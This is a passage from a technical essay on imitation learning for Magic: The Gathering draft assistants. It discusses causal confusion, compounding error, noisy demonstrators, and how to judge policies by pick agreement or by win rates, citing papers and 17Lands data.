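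However, the bonus also absorbs anything the assumptions leave out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints when the record omits part of the situation. If the players in the example were misinformed about the rare, their error would show up in this method as a love of owning it.

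### When the player knew more than the clone

Suppose a player passes three strong red cards to the left in the first pack of a draft. The second pack travels the other way, so the neighbours who received those cards now decide what reaches the player. If they have started collecting red, few good red cards will arrive. A blue rare can then be a better pick than a red common that is stronger on average.

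Suppose this is true in half of the drafts with a certain pack and pool, and the common is the better pick in the other half. Players who remember what they passed choose correctly every time. A clone is given only the pack and the pool, and people in its training data take each card half the time, so it chooses correctly half the time, and more data won't improve it. The noisy-rationality formula would imply that players value the two cards equally, although they had a clear preference in every draft.

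A builder using 17Lands data can fix this by giving the clone the earlier packs. But extra information can also make a clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone can predict the recorded braking very well from the light alone. On the road, however, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so a clone that relies on the light never starts braking. If the dashboard were hidden, the clone would have to learn when to brake from other cues, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

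De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment that shows the same symptom. Two clones with the same design learned to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and one also received the car's recent path.

| Clone's input | Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current view and recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Current view only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

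The clone with more information predicted the recorded driver better but drove worse. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the difference in distance was large. This is probably because drivers mostly continue what they were just doing, so a clone can score well by continuing too. It then fails when something has to change. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

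De Haan and colleagues ran other experiments that came closer than that one to isolating the cause. They trained clones to play Atari games and, for some of the clones, showed the previous action as a small number on the screen. In *Pong*, the clones that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the clones that didn't, but scored fewer points when they played.

Something similar could happen with rares. Suppose half of all players are collectors who take the rare 90% of the time, and the rest take it 30% of the time. A clone that has no information about the player gives the rare a 60% chance of being picked. If the player already took a rare from an earlier pack, the player is probably a collector, and the chance rises to 75%. If the player passed that rare, the chance falls to about 38%. This adjustment suits a practice opponent but not an assistant, because a user who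 took one rare for its strength would then get advice suited to a collector, even though having one rare is no reason to take another.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset to use. They either ask an expert about situations in which the subsets lead to different actions, or let the network act with different subsets and compare the total scores. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion subsets, so they estimate the usefulness of each input separately instead of trying every combination. In *Pong* and one other Atari game, acting and comparing scores removed the harm from the extra number. Asking an expert didn't work in the Atari games, and the researchers had not yet tried either method on realistic driving.

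### The right card for the player who took it

A pick can also look wrong because the person judging it assumes better play afterwards than the player can manage. This seems to matter in *Magic*, where strong drafters win far more often with Clockwork Drawbridge than weak ones do. Researchers can test the effect directly in chess by choosing a move for a player in a given position and letting the player finish the game.

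*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing that move. One was to pick the move that the engine Stockfish considers best, which assumes near-perfect play from then on. The other was to pick the move with the highest action value when the person continues in their usual way. For example, a sacrifice that wins by force may be the best move for an engine, but a beginner who misses the follow-up just loses a piece.

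To estimate the second kind of value, the researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from human games, with the players' ratings as an input. It predicts the moves a player of a given rating would make and how the game would end. They then took 100,000 positions at each of five ratings, applied each type of advice once, and had the network play out every game 64 times.

The moves chosen with a human's later play in mind won more often than Stockfish's at every rating, by more than two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. Stronger players are better able to use the engine's moves, so allowing for their mistakes helps less. However, the simulation favours the human-based moves because the same network recommended them and played the rest of the game.

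Narayanan and colleagues recruited 20 players from chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each game began just after a move chosen by Stockfish, by the human-based method or by imitation of a typical player. The games used positions where the network predicted that the human-based move would do at least 20 points better than the alternatives. For players rated below 2000, the human-based move did significantly better than both alternatives, with a lead of more than 35 points at the lowest ratings. It did no better than Stockfish's move at the highest ratings, so the network had apparently underestimated how well strong players follow up on an engine's ideas.

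The study shows that engine-best moves can be the wrong advice for weaker players, but not that they usually are. The positions were extreme cases, and the predicted difference was small in ordinary ones. The players also had to accept the move, while real users can ignore advice.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) paired a Maia network, which imitates people, with a version of the chess engine Leela of similar strength, and added a manager to choose between them whenever they disagreed. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, Maia averaged 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. With a strong version of Stockfish as manager, the team averaged 0.50. A manager trained only on the results of the team's games averaged 0.54, although its input didn't include the two proposed moves.

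The strong Stockfish would have averaged 0.94 if it had played the games itself. As a manager, it rated each move as though it would play the rest of the game. The trained manager knew the team, but its advantage over Stockfish disappeared when one team member was clearly stronger than the other.

For the rare pick, which card is stronger depends on who is drafting. Drafters in general may win 57% of games with the common and 54% with the rare. But someone who always drafts slow decks might win 53% with the common and 55% with the rare, and that person was right to take the rare. It would be a mistake to recommend the rare to everyone else based on a clone trained on that person's picks.

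The best advice also depends on how much of the later play the assistant controls. In the chess simulations, human-based advice worked better than Stockfish's moves when the assistant stepped in rarely, and worse when it stepped in often. Human-based advice stayed ahead when the assistant chose up to half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to about one move in 20 for players rated 2400. A draft assistant that advises on all 45 picks can recommend a card that needs particular partners, because it can recommend those partners later. It still has to allow for how the user will play the games.

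### Data that would separate the explanations

All four explanations fit the existing row in the log, but they differ in what they predict when something else changes.

| Explanation | Further data | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudgement | Picks by players who have seen accurate win rates for both cards | More of them take the common |
| Wish to own the card | Each player's collection at the time of the pick | Fewer take the rare once they have all the copies they can use |
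| Knowledge of earlier packs | Picks from the same pack and pool after different earlier packs | The pick depends on what the player passed |
| Own later play | Games after a random choice of card, with the player drafting and playing on | This player wins more with the rare |

Players' collections would probably be the easiest data to add, since the company that runs Arena must already know which cards each player owns. A deck can hold at most four copies of most cards, so a player with four has little reason to want a fifth. If such players take the rare as often as everyone else, wanting to own it isn't the main reason for the pick.

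Showing players the win rates to test for misjudgement may also persuade someone who had a good private reason for taking the rare to switch to a worse card. Asking players to estimate both cards' win rates before they pick would avoid this. If they think the rare's win rate is two points higher than the other card's when it is actually three points lower, they have misjudged the difference by five points, and that error could explain their picks even if they had no wish to own the rare.

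Players learn about a new set as they play, so when they made a pick is also evidence. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They assume that the learner's average loss from not making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well at identifying the best choice by trusting the learner's most recent one, but no method can guarantee to recover how much better the best choice is than the others.

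If players stop picking the rare after a few weeks, it may be because they discovered that it was weak or because they now own it. Only the collection data would distinguish the two. Drafters learn slowly from their own results, so a habit that persists for weeks could still be a mistake.

To test whether knowledge of earlier packs affects a pick, a website like Draftsim could show many people the same pack and pool while varying the cards they had passed. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) applies a similar idea to simulated control tasks, changing the starting situation to find out which inputs a clone should ignore. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where a person looked to steer a clone away from irrelevant parts of the image. A drafting site could similarly record which cards a player examined and for how long, which would also help to identify misclicks.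 Draftsim doesn't record how long each pick took.

A player's later play is the hardest explanation to test, because one person won't play enough games with either card to measure a three-point difference. Researchers would have to pool players who draft and play alike, which is difficult with public logs that omit players' identities.

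## Do errors grow over a sequence of decisions?

Pick agreement tests each choice in a situation that a human player reached. A clone that drafts by itself has to build on its own earlier picks, including the bad ones, so one mistake can lead to others. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Suppose the clone holds six red and black cards and then takes a weak green card that hardly any player would take. The human records contain few pools like this one, so the clone has learned little about what to pick next. Having one green card may make it more likely to take another, which would make its pool even less like those in the records.

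A test on held-out drafts can't show whether errors grow over a draft, because the test restores the human's pool before every pick. If the clone disagrees with the player at the seventh pick, it still makes the eighth pick from a pool that contains the card the player took.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical bound on this kind of loss. Let T be the number of decisions in the sequence, and let ε be the clone's average chance of choosing differently from the expert in the situations the expert reaches. Each decision has a loss between 0 and 1.

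The chance that the clone leaves the expert's path at some point is at most the sum of T separate chances, or Tε. After that, the records offer no assurance about what the clone will do. In the worst case every decision costs 1, for a total of T. So

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε.

With 45 picks and a 1% error rate, the clone would make 0.45 wrong picks per draft if its error rate stayed at 1% regardless of earlier picks. The bound is 45² × 0.01, or about 20. The clone would reach 20 only in an extreme case, where its initial errors all come at the first pick and every pick after an error is wrong. If the initial errors were spread evenly over the draft, the same reasoning would give about 10.

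Quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case where a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T + 1)) / (4ε).

One task that fits the formula is writing "left, right, left, right", where each word must be the opposite of the last. One slip puts every later word out of step until a second slip corrects the sequence. With T = 45 and ε = 1%, the program makes 7.9 mistakes on average instead of 0.45.

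The bound is not useful for actual draft clones. DraftFM's top choice differs from the player's about 31% of the time, and at that rate the bound would allow more than 600 wrong picks in a draft of 45 picks. The bound also counts all of that disagreement as error, though much of it comes from players differing among themselves.

Ross and colleagues give a tighter bound for mistakes that a player can recover from. Let u be the most that one wrong choice can worsen the result if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The clone then does worse than the expert by at most uTε, which grows linearly with the horizon T. In the three-card example, taking A instead of B lowers the win rate by three percentage points. If no wrong pick lowered it by more, a 1% error rate over 45 picks would lower it by at most 3 × 45 × 0.01 = 1.35 points. But this ε is the error rate in situations that the clone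 itself reaches, and a log contains no expert picks for those.

### Asking the demonstrator about the clone's own situations

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects the missing answers. An expert first demonstrates the task, and a clone learns from the records. The clone then acts while the expert states what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The builder adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new clone on all of it and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor clone doesn't spend all its time in hopeless situations.

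The researchers tried this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. An ordinary clone kept falling off no matter how many laps of human driving it learned from, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from the clone's mistakes. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles because its expert, a planning program, always jumped from farther away. DAgger's clones also got stuck at first, but they learned how to get free from the expert's answers.

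The gain was smaller in a handwriting task, where the clone read a word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help with the next. The clone identified 83.6% of letters correctly with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. Ross and colleagues point out that the clone's guesses affected only a small part of its input. Drafting falls between this task and the kart in how much the clone's choices affect its later input. The clone's picks make up its whole pool but have little effect on the packs it receives.

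A builder could use DAgger for drafting by letting a clone draft on a practice site and asking a strong player what they would take from each pack, given the clone's pool. The 17Lands files can't supply those answers, because they contain only the picks that players made with their own pools.

### When cloning doesn't pay for the horizon

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra, 2024) shows that cloning with log loss can avoid the classical penalty. The main step is to treat a whole sequence as one observation. The log losses of a draft's 45 picks add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would make all 45.

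Suppose an expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, while a candidate policy has a 1% chance of choosing differently at every pick. The candidate would match all 45 picks in a draft with probability 0.99^45, or about 64%. After 20 drafts, the expert's picks are more than 8,000 times as probable under the expert's own policy as under the candidate, so training would strongly favour the expert's policy. If drafts were ten times as long, the candidate would have ten times as many chances to go wrong in each one, but two drafts would provide as much evidence against it as 20 of the shorter ones. The extra chances for error in a longer draft are therefore cancelled by the extra evidence each draft provides against a bad policy.

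Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result as

D ≤ constant × ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of recorded sequences and |Π| is the number of policies training chooses among. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. D is the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's sequences and the demonstrator's. It is 0 if the clone produces each sequence as often as the demonstrator does, and 1 if they have no sequences in common. If the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation, the clone's expected loss is at most a constant times R × D, where R is the range of possible outcomes for the whole sequence.

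The horizon appears in neither formula. R can grow with the horizon if every decision has a separate penalty, but a draft's win rate runs from 0% to 100% however many picks there are. Two other conditions matter more: the network must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, and the aim must be to match the demonstrator. If half of all players wrongly take A, a clone that matches them perfectly will take A half the time. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, a clone's shortfall grows with the horizon, but they compared the clone with an optimal policy, so the two results don't conflict.

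### Steering and other continuous actions

A clone that picks from a list can match the expert's choice exactly, but one that picks a value on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, will nearly always miss slightly. Simchowitz and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that seem unlikely to amplify them. For example, an error that grew by 10% at each step would be about 73 times as large after 45 steps. When the choices are discrete, errors grow at most polynomially.

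Thomas Zhang (not the Zhang who led *Transcendence*), Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that robot builders already use. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without checking the situation in between. This keeps errors from building up if the robot is stable by itself, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades. Many robot arms are stable in this way because a simple controller keeps pulling them towards their target position. If a disturbance shrinks to 90% of its size at each step, a constant error per step can never add up to more than ten times its own size. A clone that reacts at every step can ruin this stability by responding wrongly to its own small errors, and chunking gives it fewer chances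 to do so.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when the robot isn't stable by itself, no learning method can always avoid exponential growth in errors using only the expert's ordinary demonstrations. The other remedy is to change the data. Builders add random disturbances to some of the expert's movements and record how the expert responds, so the clone also learns to recover. Zhang and colleagues prove that this prevents exponential growth, provided the expert can recover from small disturbances. Builders don't have to question the expert repeatedly, and in a simulated running task this approach did about as well as more elaborate methods that require repeated questioning.

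### Learning what a noisy expert would have done without the noise

All these results concern matching a demonstrator who acts well. The players in a draft log make mistakes, and an assistant should recommend what they would pick without those mistakes. Sriraman and colleagues, who include Block, examine how much data this takes. They write the demonstrator's policy as

π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s),

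where π* is the clean expert and η is the chance that the choice comes from a noise policy ν instead. Beliaev and colleagues used the same kind of mixture, with expertise 1 − η and uniform guessing as the noise. Sriraman and colleagues begin with the easiest case, in which the learner knows both η and ν. It can then look for the clean policy that, once mixed with the noise, best explains the records.

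For learning from a fixed set of records, their theorem gives

D ≤ constant × (1 + ηκ) × (1 − η)^−(H + 2) × ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here H is the horizon, and D compares the learned policy with the clean expert. The number κ limits how much weight the noise can put on options that the policies rarely choose. If the policies always make the same choice in the same situation, κ can be 1, and its factor is then at most 2. To keep the same bound on D as noise increases, n has to grow roughly in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H + 2). (The informal version at the start of the paper puts the logarithm inside the exponent, apparently by mistake.)

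The table gives this factor for 45 picks. Its last column divides four million drafts, about the size of Ward's collection, by the factor.

| Noise per pick | Factor | Clean drafts that four million noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 2.5 million |
| 5% | 11 | 360,000 |
| 10% | 141 | 28,000 |
| 20% | 36,000 | 110 |

These figures are for the paper's worst case, in which two possible expert policies agree on everything except the last decision, and any corrupted choice before then leads to a dead end where both behave identically. A record can help distinguish the policies only if noise corrupted none of the choices before the last one. With 45 decisions, about one record in ten meets that condition at 5% noise, and about one in 18,000 does at 20%.

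Noise also affects the last decision, where it multiplies the difference between the two policies' choice shares by 1 − η. The data needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. Together, these effects give an exponent of H + 1, one below the theorem's. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no training method limited to such records can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, at least when it has to match the clean expert very closely.

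### Asking a noisy expert along the learner's own path

In that example, a corrupted choice ruins the rest of the record because the demonstrator acts on it. Sriraman and colleagues solve this by letting the learner act and using the noisy expert only as an adviser. At each step the expert names a choice, which the learner stores as a label but doesn't carry out, so a corrupted choice spoils only one label. A learner that has mastered the first 44 decisions always reaches the last one, where at least 80% of the expert's advice is right even at 20% noise.

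If the learner matches the noisy expert's advice on its own path, the factor for converting this match into one with the clean expert falls to (1 − η)^−2. At 20% noise, that is about 1.6, compared with 36,000 for fixed records. The researchers' general algorithm still needs a number of rounds that grows with H², but H² is only about 2,000 when H is 45, and more noise doesn't make that growth exponential.

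In practice, nobody knows the noise exactly. Sriraman and colleagues have another algorithm for this case, which works if the clean expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. Suppose noise affects at most a share α of the answers and puts at most a share ρ of its weight on any single option. Their guarantee requires

α(1 + ρ) < 1, which is the same as 1 − α > αρ.

The expert names the right choice at least 1 − α of the time and any particular wrong one at most αρ of the time. So the condition ensures that the right choice is the most common answer, which a majority vote also needs. The three-card example fails the condition. Players take B, the right card, only 30% of the time, so α is 0.7. A accounts for 50 of the other 70 percentage points, so ρ is about 0.71 and α(1 + ρ) is 1.2. Asking the same players about the clone's own drafts would mostly produce more votes for A.

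### Arithmetic and school maths

Developers of language models already use a similar method called *on-policy distillation*. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model assesses each token (a word or part of a word) based on what the student has written so far. Cloning instead trains the student on complete answers written by the teacher.

Sriraman and colleagues compared cloning with two standard forms of on-policy distillation and two new ones of their own. The student samples each token from its probabilities in the standard forms but always writes its most probable token in the new ones, which leads to fewer accidental errors in its answers. The two forms in each pair differ in how they measure the gap between student and teacher.

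The first task was to add 31 numbers from 0 to 6, keeping only the remainder after division by 7 and writing out the running total at each step. The researchers trained a small teacher until it was almost perfect. They then randomly replaced each of its tokens with a random digit 20% of the time, and made every digit after the first error random. Only about one in 340 of the teacher's answers contained no errors.

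With the clean teacher, cloning learned fastest. With the noisy teacher, both new forms reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and the standard forms learned nothing, even after more than a million examples. The student therefore had to both ask the teacher for advice and avoid adding random errors of its own, because the teacher's advice became random once the student had made a mistake.

This experiment closely matches the theory's worst case, because the researchers built the dead end into the noise. They describe it as a pessimistic model. When they tried shorter sums, cloning sometimes learned faster with a little noise than with none. They suggest that mild noise exposes the learner to unusual situations, much as disturbing a robot's movements does.

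The second task used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters, and the student was a version with 270 million that began at 9.1% accuracy. The clean teacher was sampled at temperature 1 and solved 59.9% of the problems. The noisy teacher was the same model sampled at temperature 4, where it often produced strings of random characters and solved none.

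With the noisy teacher, cloning and the standard forms scored zero. Both new forms improved on the student's initial accuracy, although their teacher never solved a problem. This is possible because raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. The teacher can still favour a sensible next token when the student's answer so far makes sense, even though it soon goes wrong when writing a whole answer itself.

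With the clean teacher, all four forms of on-policy distillation did much better than cloning, and the best two reached about 40%. Noise is unlikely to explain this gap. Sriraman and colleagues think the smaller student probably can't represent the teacher's policy, in which case the guarantee from Foster and colleagues doesn't apply.

### Which results apply to a draft log

The results differ because they concern different tasks, data and goals.

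| Result | Main conditions | Effect of the horizon | Fit with a draft log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | The clone may do everything wrong after one mistake | Loss of up to T²ε | Poor, since later picks can still be good |
| DAgger | An expert answers in the clone's situations, and mistakes are recoverable | Loss of about uTε | Mistakes are recoverable, but the log lacks the answers |
| Cloning with log loss | The network can represent the demonstrator, and the aim is to match them | None, if the range of outcomes is fixed | Fairly good for practice opponents |
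| Continuous actions | The clone never matches the expert exactly | Can be exponential | Poor, since a pick is a choice from a list |
| Noisy records | The learner knows the noise, and the aim is to match the clean expert | Data grows as (1 − η)^−(H + 2) in the worst case | The aim fits an assistant, but the noise is unknown and drafts have no dead ends |
| Questions to a noisy expert | The expert advises on the learner's own path | Polynomial or none | Needs new data |

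The log-loss result comes closest to applying to a practice opponent. The range of outcomes is fixed, and one network can handle all 45 picks. But the result also requires a network that can represent the players' policy, and one like DraftFM can't, because it isn't given the earlier packs that players remember.

For an assistant, the exponential factor is probably far too high. A draft continues after a bad pick, and the player's later choices still show how people pick with a slightly worse pool. The player may also leave the bad card out of the deck. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, each pick would be a separate learning problem with a factor of about (1 − η)^−2, which is 1.1 at 5% noise and 1.6 at 20%. The true factor should be somewhat higher because mistakes change the pool.

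The log's many imperfect drafts also make compounding errors less likely. They give the clone many examples of pools with several bad early picks and what people did next, while training only on the best players would give it few. This is another reason to train on all players, as Ward does.

The unknown noise in players' choices is a more serious obstacle than the length of the draft, which is 45 picks. Even if a draft had only one pick, players' choices alone wouldn't show which popular cards they overrate.

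Builders can check for compounding error without collecting new human picks. They could let a clone complete many drafts and compare its pools with human pools after 10, 20 and 30 picks, for instance by counting the colours in each. If the clone's pools match human pools early on but differ more and more as the draft continues, its errors are probably growing.

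## Should a policy be judged by matched picks or by final results?

Comparing a clone's pools with human pools would show whether it drafts like a person, but not whether its decks win. Drafting researchers mostly report pick agreement, which is quick to compute and doesn't require anyone to play a game. DraftFM scored 12.6 million picks in under two minutes, at about 129,000 a second. The metrics listed for *MTG Draft Assistant*, an open-source model trained on 30 sets, are also top-1 agreement, top-3 agreement and log loss.

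### What pick agreement gets wrong

Pick agreement gives every miss the same weight. Suppose two policies each disagree with the players on 18 of 45 picks, so both score 60%. If each disagreement lowers the win rate by 0.05 percentage points for the first policy and 0.5 points for the second, the first policy's decks will have a win rate 0.9 points below that of the players' decks, and the second's will be 9 points below.

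Many of DraftFM's misses may have little effect on final results. In *Foundations*, its top choice matched the player's card 60.4% of the time, and the player's card was among its top three 91.1% of the time. So in 78% of the misses, the player took the model's second or third choice. In *The Brothers' War*, the figure was 67%. These figures somewhat overstate how close the model came, because every card is in the top three once only three are left. They also show only that the model ranked both cards highly, not that the cards were equally strong.

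The late picks raise the score further. With 14-card packs, three of the 42 picks are forced, so a policy that missed every real choice would still score 7%. On the three sets that Ward kept out of training, DraftFM's agreement was 49–59% at the first pick of a pack and fell to 35–51% within the first five. It rose to 72–87% by the last pick with a choice, when only two cards remain and a random pick would match half the time. Ward's correction for chance removes this effect of pack size, but it still gives a choice between two leftovers as much weight as the first pick of the draft, although the leftovers will probably not end up in the deck.

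Scoring by matched picks also rewards a policy for copying errors that players share, which is why always taking A outscores always taking B in the three-card example. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves less often than a weaker network trained on human moves did.

### Robots that succeed more as their predictions get worse

Even when the demonstrators are competent, better prediction doesn't guarantee better performance. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) introduced OCBench, a set of 28 tasks for simulated robot arms. Its demonstrators are programs designed to move like people. They follow smooth, narrow paths, vary their strategies, and occasionally make a mistake and recover.

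Clones trained on 30,000 recordings of one task and 10,000 of another began to memorise the recordings as training continued, and their loss on reserved recordings kept growing. Yet their success rate generally didn't drop. On both tasks, the final clone succeeded much more often than the version with the lowest loss. The common practice of keeping the lowest-loss version would therefore have produced a worse robot.

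The choice of loss explains only part of this. The average squared difference between the clone's and the demonstrator's movements tracked success more closely, but it levelled off while success was still rising. In another experiment, four clones received a constant supply of new demonstrations and the same information, with the numbers scaled differently for each clone. Their prediction errors were almost identical, but their success rates differed substantially.

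Park and Levine then ran the scripted demonstrator on the situations the clones had reached by themselves. How closely the clones matched its actions there predicted their success better than how closely they matched the recordings. This fits the reasoning behind DAgger.

Memorising may help because the clone follows the most similar recording closely and so stays in familiar situations, but this explanation is tentative. A draft clone can't do that, because the packs are different every time, so this result is no reason to let it memorise its data. Most of the experiments also used only two training runs. But draft researchers select models by how well they predict picks. For the final DraftFM, Ward kept the version from step 34,000 of a planned 78,822, where its agreement with players' picks on reserved drafts peaked. It isn't known whether that version also drafts best.

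### Predicting the result from the picks

Rigaux and Kashima trained a network that estimates after each pick p, the chance that the finished deck will win a game. It bases this estimate on the packs and picks so far and the player's rank.

Because an event stops at seven wins or three losses, the raw share of games won is a biased measure of p. They therefore train on the probability of the whole record:

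P(7 wins, L losses) = C(6 + L, 6) · p^7 · (1 − p)^L

P(W wins, 3 losses) = C(W + 2, 2) · p^W · (1 − p)^3

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Here it counts the possible orders of the games before the last one, since the last game must be the seventh win or the third loss. For example, a 4–3 record can happen in C(6, 2) = 15 ways.

Some win–loss records are about equally likely for weaker and stronger decks. A deck that wins 54% of its games finishes 4–3 in 12.4% of events, and one that wins 57% does so in 12.6%.

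On sets it had trained on, the network's rank correlation with observed win rates was almost twice that of simpler methods. It came close to 0.23, the researchers' estimate of the highest value that luck allows. They also tested it on *Foundations* after training on other sets:

| Method | Trained on other sets | Plus four days of *Foundations* |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate of the 23 best cards taken | 0.139 | not tested |
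| Linear regression | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Network | 0.088 | 0.164 |
| Network with card win rates | 0.153 | 0.181 |

Dividing the correlation of 0.164 by the ceiling gives about 0.7, which is roughly the correlation between the network's forecasts and the decks' true win rates, so the forecasts are better than they first appear. This estimate assumes, as the ceiling does, that true win rates have a standard deviation of five points. If they vary more, the ceiling is higher and the estimate is lower.

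A network that predicts win rates from drafts can overrate a clone that drafts like a strong player. The network can learn to recognise strong players from their rank and their picks, and those players win partly because they play well. The clone's predicted win rate would therefore include credit for playing skill it doesn't have. Training a policy to raise its predicted win rate would also reward it for finding pools that the network overrates.

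The formula also assumes that every game in an event is equally hard. Herrick (2022), in *Drafting Magic for Fun, and Maybe Profit*, simulated tournaments that pair players with similar records. With this pairing, a deck that has won its first five games faces stronger opponents than it did at first, so its record understates how good it is.

### How many games a comparison takes

To compare two options by their results, the usual formula for the number of games needed with each is

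n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*). For win rates of 54% and 57%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4935 / 0.0009, or about 4,300 games per option. Events average about six games, so each option needs about 700 events. With only 2,200 games per option, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

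| Win rates compared | Games needed per option |
|---|---|
| 54% and 55% | 38,900 |
| 54% and 57% | 4,300 |
| 54% and 59% | 1,500 |
| 54% and 64% | 380 |

Pick agreement is much easier to measure precisely than final results. Ward's figures for the three unseen sets are accurate to within a tenth of a percentage point. A builder can compare fifty versions of a network by agreement in an afternoon, but comparing them by results would take hundreds of thousands of games.

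### Why card win rates can mislead

17Lands has plenty of games for most cards, so bias is a bigger problem than noise for card win rates. Many drafters consult the *game in hand* win rate, which counts a card even if the player never casts it. MTG Arena Zone's *17Lands* prefers it to the site's other figures but warns that it overrates cards in slow decks, because players draw more cards in longer games.

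A useless card can look good for this reason. Suppose a slow deck wins half its games and often loses early, so its player sees 18 of the 40 cards in a typical win but only 12 in a typical loss. The player therefore draws any given card in 45% of wins and 30% of losses. That card's game in hand win rate is 45/(45 + 30), or 60%, even if it has no effect on the game.

A card's win rate also depends on who chooses it. Suppose strong players win 60% of their games and weak players 50%, whichever of two cards they hold. If strong players account for 70% of the games with card X and 30% of the games with card Y, X wins 57% and Y wins 53%, a difference due entirely to the players.

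Comparing players within the same win-rate bucket would remove the gap in this example. In real logs, some of the gap would probably remain, because players with similar win rates still take X more often when it suits their pool. An analyst could limit the comparison to drafts with similar pools, but pools vary so much that few drafts would be left.

Star City Games' *Using 17Lands.com As A Resource To Improve At Limited* argues that a player who settles on something that works can't know whether an untried alternative is better, and that large amounts of data help. Such data helps when other players have tried the alternative, though their results may differ from what this player would get.

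### Reweighting old drafts

The standard method of off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's results from old drafts, is *importance weighting*. It gives more weight to recorded drafts that resemble what the new policy would do. At a single pick the weight is

w = π(a | s) / h(a | s),

where π is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded card and h is the share of players who take it. In the three-card example, suppose a new policy takes A 20% of the time, B 70% and C 10%. Drafts with A get a weight of 0.4, drafts with B 2.33 and drafts with C 0.5. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 54 + 0.3 × 2.33 × 57 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 52 = 55.9%, which is what the policy would win.

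A draft's weight is the product of the weights of its picks. If the policy is 1.2 times as likely as people to make each of 45 picks, the draft's weight is 1.2^45, or nearly 3,700, so that one draft can count as much as thousands of ordinary drafts.

How much information the weighting loses depends on how far the policy departs from human play. Dividing the number of drafts by the average squared weight gives the number of equally weighted drafts that would be about as informative. The table shows this number for four million drafts, roughly the size of Ward's collection. In its first two rows, the policy raises the probability of half of the human picks and lowers the probability of the other half.

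| Policy compared with people, at each of 45 picks | Largest weight | Drafts that four million are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or 0.8 times as likely | 3,700 | 685,000 |
| 1.5 or 0.5 times as likely | 84 million | 170 |
| Always takes a card that 70% of people take | 9.3 million | less than one |

So logs can be used to evaluate a policy that departs only slightly from human play. But a draft assistant recommends one card at each pick, and at the 70% pick agreement in the last row, only about one recorded draft in 9.3 million would follow its advice from start to finish. A set has about 125,000 drafts on average, so evaluating the assistant on a single set would be even harder.

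The log also doesn't contain the human probabilities, so a builder has to estimate them with a clone. If the clone overestimates each probability by 5%, the weight for the whole draft is too small by a factor of nine. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it towards what people already do.

Logs are more useful for judging a change to one pick. If a policy changes only the first pick and the player then drafts as usual, each draft has only one weight, which is at most 3.3 for a card that 30% of people take.

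Statisticians have a partial remedy called a *doubly robust* estimate. It starts with a model's predicted result for each card, written Q̂, and uses the weighted records to correct it. For one pick, with Y as the observed result,

estimate = average of [Σ π(b | s) · Q̂(s, b) + w · (Y − Q̂(s, a))],

where the sum covers the cards b on offer and a is the card the player took.

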